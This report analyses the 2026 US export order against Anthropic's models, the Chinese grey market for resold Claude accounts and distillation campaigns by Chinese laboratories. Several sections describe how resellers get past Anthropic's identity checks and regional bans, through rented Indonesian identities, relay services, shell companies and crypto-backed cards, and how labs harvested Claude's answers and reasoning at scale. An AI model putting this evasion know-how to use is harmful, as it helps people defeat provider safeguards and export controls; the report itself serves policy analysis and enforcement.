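| User | Position under the letter |
|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No licence needed |
| Indian citizen in Ohio with a green card | No licence needed |
| Indian citizen in Ohio on a temporary work visa | Licence needed, as a deemed export to India |
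| US citizen in Paris | Licence probably needed, because the model is going abroad |
| French citizen in Paris | Licence needed |
| Ohio company with a French parent | The company is not a foreign person, but some of its staff may be |

The last row depends on where the company is incorporated. Under the January 2025 rule on weights, the seller had to go by the ultimate parent's headquarters instead, so the same Ohio company could be domestic under one test and French under the other. A seller preparing for both kinds of rule would need to know where a user is, where he has a right to live permanently, which citizenships he holds, and who owns his employer. It can't safely infer any of these from the others.

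### Why Anthropic shut everyone out

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". On 30 June, it explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

With a month's notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept Fable 5 running for people who had proved their status. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since a shutdown that hurt American customers put more pressure on the government. But Anthropic faced criminal penalties and was unsure of nearly every user's status that Friday evening, which gave it good reason to cut them off.

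### What sorting by nationality would take

Consumers who sign up for a chatbot typically give an email address and perhaps a bank card. Their network address suggests which country they are in, although they can disguise it cheaply. It does not show their citizenship. A foreign student in Boston has an American network address and probably an American bank card too.

Identity documents would help only if the provider asked for the right ones. A US driving licence isn't enough, because foreigners can hold one. A US passport or a green card would do, if the provider also matched the photograph to a live image of the applicant. But many Americans have neither, and a birth certificate has no photograph to match. A foreign passport doesn't prove that the order excludes its owner, who may also be an American citizen. The document checks that Anthropic runs on some Claude accounts would therefore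 have only partly established whether the order excluded a user.

Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them submitted documents and software could decide all but 1 percent of the cases, staff would have to review the remaining million. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 42 people. A large company could afford this but could not do it overnight.

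Business customers are much better placed than Anthropic to determine which of their employees may use Fable 5. American employers must have each new employee state whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. A company's administrator could use those records to turn on Fable 5 for eligible employees, and Anthropic could ask the company to certify that it had done so. Contractors and staff in foreign offices would need a separate check, and Anthropic would have to take the company's word for all of it.

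The employer also has to find ways people use the models without logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the models. For example, a French engineer who has never had a Claude account might type a question into her company's bug tracker, which sends it to Fable 5 under the company's API key. Anthropic would see only that key, not who typed the question.

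Sorting is harder still for users of an app built on the API. If a booking system for dentists includes a chat assistant that runs on Fable 5, Anthropic knows the software firm and the firm knows the patient's name and appointment, but neither has any reason to know her citizenship. The firm could require patients to show a passport, but it would surely switch to another model instead. Some integrations adopt the latest model automatically, Greenberg Traurig points out, so the firm might not know that it was using Fable 5.

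Anthropic sold Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and a sale through a cloud platform puts another company between Anthropic and the user. The cloud company knows who pays the bill. The customer may choose the region where the machines are, but the region doesn't show who is sending the requests. One workable arrangement would be for the customer to certify each user's status and for the cloud company to attach a yes or no to each request. Anthropic would not have to handle passports, but it would be relying on a certificate from a customer it had not checked, passed on by a platform it did not run.

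### Whether using a hosted model is an export

This effort assumes that letting somebody use a model on Anthropic's machines counts as exporting it, which is doubtful. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to repair the safeguard.

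A more inventive theory is that the models' answers are controlled "technology". The regulations define that term to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a detailed answer about attacking a computer system might qualify. According to the Harvard essay, however, Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any particular answers or the controlled items they would help to build. The theory could support blocking some answers, but hardly a ban on ordinary uses such as asking Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

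In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Congress would have had little reason to consider the bill if BIS already had that power.

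The government could best reply that access allows distillation, which may eventually give a foreign laboratory much of what the weights would. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect because a rival may find distillation easier and more valuable than reconstructing source code. But that seems a reason for Congress to change the law, and a weak reason to read the existing rule as covering access.

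No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it set aside. The company dropped the case once Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Judging by the published arguments, the government had a decent case for controlling who handles the model weights but a poor one for controlling who queries the models.

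### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

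The list made access depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality. An approved power company no longer had to separate employees who were citizens from those on visas, and Anthropic only had to identify the company. Glasswing already worked in a similar way, except that the government now decided who was on the list.

On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments required Anthropic to find out anybody's nationality. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep them or if circumstances changed.

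Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return to the cloud platforms later. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the request to limit it

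Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

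OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and gave the government the partners' names. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. After more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July.

OpenAI had a far easier job than Anthropic because it could start with no customers and add them one at a time, while Anthropic had to work out whom to remove from a product already in use.

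OpenAI's Altman described the arrangement as customer-by-customer approval, but a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official cited an executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models and invites developers to voluntarily share them for testing. The official was probably right about the law, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two best models, so refusing would have been risky.

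### The case for speed and the case for a defined process

By the government's account, the order was a last resort. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. Writing a general rule can take months, and attackers could have used the weakness in the meantime. Hoefer argues more broadly that a government that waits for proof may act too late, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

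Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic had an interest in taking this position, but two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised similar concerns in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted.

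The most important question is whether other models have the same ability. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already get and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. That approach seems better, since a ban achieves little if attackers can use a rival's model the same day. It is also harder to apply, because officials must know what all the other models can do.

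Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the government had assessed the risk itself and that such letters do not require the review by other departments that licence applications get. Asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

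Speed and a defined process are easier to combine for API access than for weights, because a suspension would not affect copies of the weights that customers already held. A law could let officials suspend a hosted model for a few days on reasonable suspicion, then require written reasons and an independent test to extend the suspension. If the suspicion proved wrong, the provider could switch the model back on, as Anthropic did. The interruption would still be harmful. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the June order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, and some European lawmakers took it as a reason not to depend on American models.

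Congress had not passed such a law by late November 2026, and the Remote Access Security Act had not become law either. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November removed the unenforced control on weights and regulates remote use of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule's application depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a data centre need not ask for its users' passports. The rule also gives BIS a new power to impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter. But the rule is written for chips, so a laboratory can't learn from it which model abilities would lead to another letter like the one Anthropic received.

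## Resold Claude accounts and rented identities

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to sort its users by nationality. Anthropic's own rules depend on where a user is and who controls the user's employer, and they exclude everyone in mainland China. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude anyway. By November 2026 some of them were also selling a way to get past Anthropic's identity check for about US$10, and people in Indonesia were opening accounts for strangers at one to three dollars each.

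### Anthropic's rules from 2024 to November 2026

The oldest rule is that Anthropic offers Claude only in the places on its public list, *Where can I access Claude?*, which excludes mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran. Anthropic (2024) already applied the list to customers who used Claude through Google's cloud platform, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind business customers and their users to it.

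A company can get around a ban on sales to its country by buying through a subsidiary abroad. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said that companies from China and other restricted regions were doing this. From September 2025, it therefore barred any organisation that such regions control through ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that a government such as China's could force these companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to improve their own models.

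Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, called Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. An Anthropic executive estimated the effect on revenue to be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents. Inc. Russia reports that the company did this in particular situations and when people signed up from certain countries, and that several hundred Russian users lost access in May. Anthropic tightened enforcement again in July, after reports that Chinese companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance had kept using Claude through routes such as overseas subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud platform. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly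 Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts worldwide.

On 1 October, Anthropic began closing Claude accounts used by people in Russia and Hong Kong. Inc. Russia reports that some of the Russian users had paid $200 a month for the Max subscription and had worked from the same foreign network address for more than a year. Anthropic's notices cited suspicious signals and offered an appeal. If these accounts broke the rules from the start, Anthropic took a long time to notice them or to act.

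A new version of the regional policy took effect on 12 November. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* focuses on majority control. The policy excludes companies controlled by people or organisations from unsupported regions, even if the companies are registered elsewhere. It also covers Claude models accessed through cloud platforms and authorised resellers, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). Anthropic had said on 8 October that it was clarifying existing rules, and The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) notes that Russian citizenship alone does not exclude anyone.

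| User | Position under the November policy |
|---|---|
| Russian citizen in Austria, working for an independent Austrian company | May use Claude |
| Russian citizen in Austria, working for a Russian company | May not use Claude for that company |
| Austrian company with a Russian majority owner | May not use Claude |
| Austrian citizen living in Moscow | May not use Claude there |

Anthropic therefore needs to know where its users are and who controls their employers, but not anyone's citizenship, which it was unable to establish in June. A passport is poor evidence of where a user is or who controls their employer.

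Enforcement also costs Anthropic money. According to the filing for its planned share sale, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke its rules supplied an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That estimate covers every kind of violation, so customers in unsupported regions supplied at most that share.

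### What the identity check asks for

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the identity check as it stood in August 2026. Users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. They need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card with their photograph, and may have to take a live selfie with their phone. Anthropic does not accept scans, digital licences, student cards or temporary paper documents.

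An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it also needs an identity document. The listed requirements do not include details of the organisation's owners, although whether many companies may use Claude depends on who owns them.

Persona, the company that also handled identity documents for OpenAI's cyber programme, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to decide an appeal, but keeps no copies. Users get several attempts, and those who still fail can ask Anthropic's staff to review the case. This process is more forgiving than OpenAI's. Anthropic can still ban an account after its owner passes verification.

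### Sellers, prices and scale

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Zilan Qian's May 2026 investigation for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, describes a resale market of specialists who mostly never deal with one another directly. Some acquire accounts in bulk, while others supply phone numbers or payment cards. Businesses called "transfer stations" sit in the middle, passing Chinese customers' requests to Claude and sending back the answers. A transfer station that loses its accounts can presumably buy more from another merchant. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that the investigation rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and that some of its claims have not been independently confirmed.

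Access through these businesses could cost as little as a tenth of Anthropic's official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*. Some sellers can charge so little because they split one $200 subscription among dozens of users or use accounts opened with stolen cards. Others substitute a different model for the one the customer paid for, or store and sell customers' prompts, so a programmer who pastes in his employer's source code may be giving it to strangers.

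Nobody has a reliable measure of the market's size. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of 80,000 in its headline and more than 10,800 in its summary, though the two may count different things. DT Next repeats a claim that six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building resold AI access, and that tens of thousands of such businesses exist across China. It took the claim from a South Korean newspaper that relied in part on The Information, an American outlet. Participants in Russia's market valued platforms that give companies access to foreign AI models, including Claude, at about 3 billion roubles a year, Vedomosti reports.

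*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Claude is especially popular with Chinese programmers, even though Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open models. Other buyers of resold accounts want Claude's answers to train rival models.

### People paid to open accounts in Indonesia

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an investigation by Francis Cheng, a journalist in Hong Kong, into the source of some of the resold accounts. Chinese resellers had sent people by motorcycle through Java and Sumatra to recruit Indonesians to open and verify Claude accounts. Anthropic offers Claude in Indonesia, so the recruits were entitled to accounts of their own.

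One recruit, a 24-year-old whom Cheng calls Victoria, answered an offer on X. Brokers in a group chat gave her an email address and a payment card, which she used to open an account and buy a subscription. She never learned who would use the account. She earned 16,000 rupiah (about US$1), which she estimated was 3 percent of her monthly income.

Azwa, a university student, did the same kind of work and then recruited about 20 other people. Each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah, or about US$3. She kept 20,000 and gave the recruit 30,000. Sometimes the recruit had to pass a face check, and if that failed, the job ended. Azwa didn't know the name of the business she was working for.

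The retail price was higher but still low. On 8 November the Indonesian publication Siberaman counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers who offered help with Claude's identity check, Cheng reports, and prices started at 65 yuan. That is about US$9.75 at the exchange rate Cheng uses, so for a buyer with a $200 monthly subscription:

Added cost in the first month: 9.75 ÷ 200 ≈ 5%

Added cost over a year: 9.75 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 0.4%

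Another shop charged a one-time fee of $20, or 10 percent of the first month's price. Neither fee would discourage someone already planning to spend $200 a month on Claude.

This arrangement requires no forged documents. A woman living in a supported country presents her own identity card, and her face matches the photograph. Even NIST's highest level of assurance would confirm only that she is who she claims to be. A programmer in Shenzhen then signs in to the account, so Anthropic has an accurate record of a person who may never send Claude a request.

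People sold identity checks for cryptocurrency exchanges before they sold them for Claude. In 2019 a buyer in Beijing paid 600 yuan, about US$90, for someone else's documents so that he could join a token sale on an exchange. In 2024 recruiters in Indonesia were offering people up to 30,000 rupiah to verify an exchange account. Cheng calculates a fall of about 98 percent, but this compares what a buyer paid with what a worker earned. Comparing the 600 yuan with the 65-yuan listing is fairer and gives a fall of about 89 percent, though the services still differ. A broker who had arranged checks for exchanges told Cheng that mostly the same people overseas now did the work for Claude.

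The recruits take a risk they may not understand. Persona could have a woman's face and identity card on file as proof that she owns an account somebody else controls. If that person uses it to commit a crime, investigators will find her first. She might also have trouble getting an account for herself later. Bagong Suyanto, a sociologist at Airlangga University, told Cheng that Indonesians in informal work often don't ask many questions about where the money comes from.

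### What bans do to buyers

Buyers can lose a resold account at any time. One seller of verification warned that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the check, and offered no refund. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an image-generation company in China, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 accounts. He usually needs six or seven at once for his work.

Buyers also have little protection against the sellers. Macheng Shen, an AI researcher, paid 1,250 yuan, about US$190, for a Max account after Anthropic banned two of his. When he first tried to sign in to the Google account that came with it, somebody had already changed the password. The shop offered a refund after he complained on X, but he was still waiting for it when Cheng wrote.

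A simple calculation shows how much more a ban can hurt than the fee for the identity check. Suppose a buyer pays $200 for a month and $9.75 for the check, and gets nothing back if Anthropic closes the account:

| Days of use before the ban | Cost per day of use |
|---|---|
| 30 (no ban in the first month) | $6.99 |
| 10 | $20.98 |
| 3 | $69.92 |

An account that lasts a full month would cost $6.67 a day without the identity check, which adds about 32 cents a day. A ban after ten days triples the daily cost. To raise the cost that much with the identity check alone, Anthropic would have to make the check so hard that sellers charged about $430 to pass it. Anthropic would probably do better to find resold accounts a few days sooner.

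Bans hurt the customers of a large transfer station much less than they hurt someone who buys a whole account for personal use. If 30 people share an account, each loses about $7 when it closes, and the operator may switch them to another one before they notice.

Some buyers change their behaviour. Liu has added three accounts for Google's Gemini and said that if he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini. Switching would help Anthropic enforce its own policy but do little for the broader aim of keeping American AI from companies in China, since he would still be using an American model.

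These stories come from people who agreed to talk to a reporter or complained in public, so they are not a representative sample of buyers. Cheng found no data on how long rented accounts typically last. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic catches most resold accounts within days or misses most of them for months.

### What payments can show

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines payments in this market. The company surveyed 100 services that relay requests to American models and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar). It also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after a new American model came out. This fits the idea that customers hurry to try new models, but Chainalysis says the data can't confirm the cause.

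Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in showing that tracing works, and the 100 services in its sample may not be typical of the market. But the basic method is sound. Anyone can read the transfers on a public blockchain, so an investigator can see when hundreds of wallets pay into one that regularly pays another. According to *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款* (方, 2026), the company argues that investigators can use these patterns to find the hubs that connect services, users and payment processors.

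A cryptocurrency ledger doesn't show who owns a wallet. To get a name, an investigator usually has to ask an exchange or payment company that checked the owner's identity, and the owner may have used a rented identity there too. Many services also accept WeChat and Alipay. Chinese companies hold those payment records and have little reason to give them to an American AI laboratory.

The reseller also has to pay Anthropic. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist into payment cards that draw on cryptocurrency. Some issuers advertised weak identity checks, or none, and Chinese users were paying for Claude and ChatGPT with such cards. The cards look much like any other Visa or Mastercard to a merchant. Anthropic could refuse cards from the issuers with the weakest checks, but this would also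 turn away some people in countries with unstable currencies who use the same cards to keep their money in something more stable.

### Companies set up to sign contracts

According to DT Next, some resellers have moved from personal accounts to business ones by setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which then sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business. This claim is third-hand as well, but Anthropic's rules would be poorly suited to stopping this method, because a shell company has a legal name, an address and a registration number, and its director can show a real passport.

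The ownership rule works best against companies that are open about who owns them. If a Chinese group owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company that owns all of a software firm in Dubai, the firm's accounts will probably reveal the Chinese parent. But a reseller could pay a local resident to hold the shares in the resident's name. The ownership records would then show an independent Dubai company, just as the identity check shows an independent Indonesian user.

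Anthropic can afford to investigate a large business customer more thoroughly than a subscriber. Ten hours of investigation at $100 an hour would cost 1 percent of a contract worth $100,000 a year. The investigator could ask for audited accounts, speak to some of the staff and find out what the company sells. After the company signs, Anthropic could compare the company's usage with its size. A firm with five employees might use as much Claude as 500 programmers because it runs a popular product, but it should then be able to name that product.

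When a customer buys through Amazon, Amazon would have to do this work or give Anthropic enough information to do it.

### Harmless users whom the rules exclude

The November policy allows Claude in Ukraine except in five regions, which Russia occupies in whole or in part. Anthropic used the regions' administrative borders, so people in the Ukrainian-controlled cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson also lost access, according to Izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*. The ban also applies to companies registered in the five regions, even if their staff work elsewhere in Ukraine or abroad.

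Identity checks can't solve this problem, because these users are honest about who they are. Anthropic would need a more accurate map of the front line and would need to keep it up to date. That seems reasonable to ask for two cities, though other technology companies have used the same crude boundary.

Chinese citizens abroad may lose accounts they are entitled to. Some users reported that Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified with a Chinese passport, while others kept their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). These reports are unrepresentative, and the closures may have had other causes, such as earlier use from inside China, so they can't show whether Anthropic treats a Chinese passport as a warning sign. If it does, it is using nationality as a rough substitute for location, and a student from Shanghai who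 lives in Vienna could lose her account.

Even users who pass the ID checks give up some privacy. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access for Chinese* (2026) raised the concern that Chinese users would be sending passport images and facial data to an American company at a time of political tension. It also predicted that older accounts would become valuable, because new users would face checks that existing users had avoided.

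### Which further measures might help

Anthropic could limit each identity to one account, as OpenAI already does, but that alone would do little to stop resellers. A reseller who wanted 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 people, and paying them 50,000 rupiah each would cost about $3,000 in total. That is 1.5 percent of the $200,000 the reseller would spend on one month of subscriptions at $200 each.

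It could matter a good deal if combined with quick bans. If each account lasted ten days, the reseller would need 3,000 new people a month to keep 1,000 accounts running. The fees would still be only $9,000, but he would also have to find the people. Azwa recruited about 20 in all, so he would need around 150 recruiters like her every month, and they would eventually have no friends left to recruit.

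Repeating the check would also make the recruits harder to manage. A monthly check at the November price would add 5 percent to every month's bill instead of only the first. A check at a random time, with an hour to respond, would be more effective because the recruit would have to stay reachable for as long as the account lasted. Some sellers may be ready for this. One shop described its accounts as rentals that both the customer and the person who registered could use, so the two presumably stay in contact.

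Random checks would annoy honest customers much more than verification has so far worried resellers' customers. If a million subscribers each had one random check a month and 2 percent missed the deadline because they were asleep or on a plane, Anthropic would lock out 20,000 people a month. It would be better to repeat the check only after something suspicious, such as a sign-in from a new country or use by what looks like several people at once. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described identity verification as one of several detection systems, which seems the right role for it.

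Penalties for resale are attractive because sellers advertise openly, but such penalties are hard to impose. The person who agreed to Anthropic's terms may be a villager who earned a dollar, and suing her would be cruel and achieve nothing. The shop that sold the account may be in China and may never have signed a contract with Anthropic. It is doubtful that US export controls cover the use of a hosted model at all, as the dispute over the June order showed, although Chainalysis presents the trade as a way around them. The buyers clearly break Anthropic's own policy, but a Chinese court has little reason to help an American company keep Chinese customers away.

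Anthropic has more power over businesses that want to keep buying from it. It could require authorised resellers and large customers to pay a deposit, forfeited if they passed access to anyone the policy excludes. A shell company would then risk losing more than its registration fee. But a small, legitimate start-up might struggle to afford the deposit, so Anthropic would probably have to waive it for customers it had investigated properly.

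## Copying campaigns against Claude, 2026

Some buyers of resold Claude accounts build rival models and want Claude's answers as training material. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. In September it described further campaigns by seven laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

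### Why a copier needs so many answers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. The student can also learn from the teacher's reasoning, or from its judgements about which answers are better, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains. One good answer about a sorting program teaches the student little beyond that program. To learn the teacher's general programming skill, the student needs examples in many languages, with many kinds of mistake, so the developer has to ask a great many different questions. Each question may be harmless, and a provider can hardly refuse to explain a sorting program because the answer might train a rival. The provider therefore has to work out who is asking, and whether thousands of apparently separate customers are really one.

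### The February disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, largely from metadata (information about a request other than its text).

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share | What it sought | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
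|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on political subjects that would satisfy censors | Metadata that led to specific researchers; shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Coding, data analysis, vision, and the use of tools and computers | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
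| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding and the use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

Metadata that leads to a named researcher is good evidence that the researcher used the account, but weaker evidence of what the laboratory did with the answers. DeepSeek could plausibly have sent 150,000 requests just to compare Claude with its own model, so Anthropic's case against it depends on the content of the requests. The case against MiniMax is stronger on this point. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

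Anthropic said other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. But it described the metadata without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

### Seven laboratories in September

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, gave a figure for Alibaba more than five times as high, over a partly overlapping period. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

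| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
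| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

All the totals are Anthropic's own figures. They are a poor way to rank the campaigns because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high.

Anthropic was more specific this time about what the laboratories did with Claude's answers. It said, for example, that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to help train three versions of its Qwen model. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and SenseTime used it to write the software for distillation. Anthropic may have known so much because some of the laboratories described their work to Claude.

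Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model, or one of DeepSeek's models. One customer, who Anthropic believed was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. Another was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and his requests exposed live credentials for a government database. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, but it could not have learned much by asking these users to identify themselves, because they did not know they were using Claude.

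SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. A laboratory can therefore distil Claude to some extent without opening an account. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own resale service behind a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic took this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to harvest the conversations. That inference seems fair, although reselling popular models may simply be profitable.

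### Replies from Moonshot and Beijing

In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the company told Chinese media the improvements came from changes to the model's architecture. The denial covers only Kimi K3 and came before the September report, so it doesn't address the claim that Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude. DeepSeek and MiniMax don't appear to have replied publicly.

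The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the American accusations in the spring and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reports. In private talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the campaign against distillation to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

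### Ordinary accounts in an unusual group

The February totals give a surprisingly modest average:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. If they lasted three months, 670 exchanges would be about seven a day, which a programmer might easily send in a morning.

In the September report, Anthropic mentions 5,380 fraudulent Moonshot accounts in connection with a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests, or about 56 per account. Dividing Moonshot's 23 million exchanges by the same number of accounts would give about 4,300 per account, but that average would be misleading because the account figure is tied to the ten-day period.

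OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models, with requests spread even more thinly across users. Tom's Hardware reports that 16,000 of the requests, mostly from two days in July, came from over 4,000 users. OpenAI believed that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were working together.

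| Activity | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's case, two days | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 13 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day | 860 |

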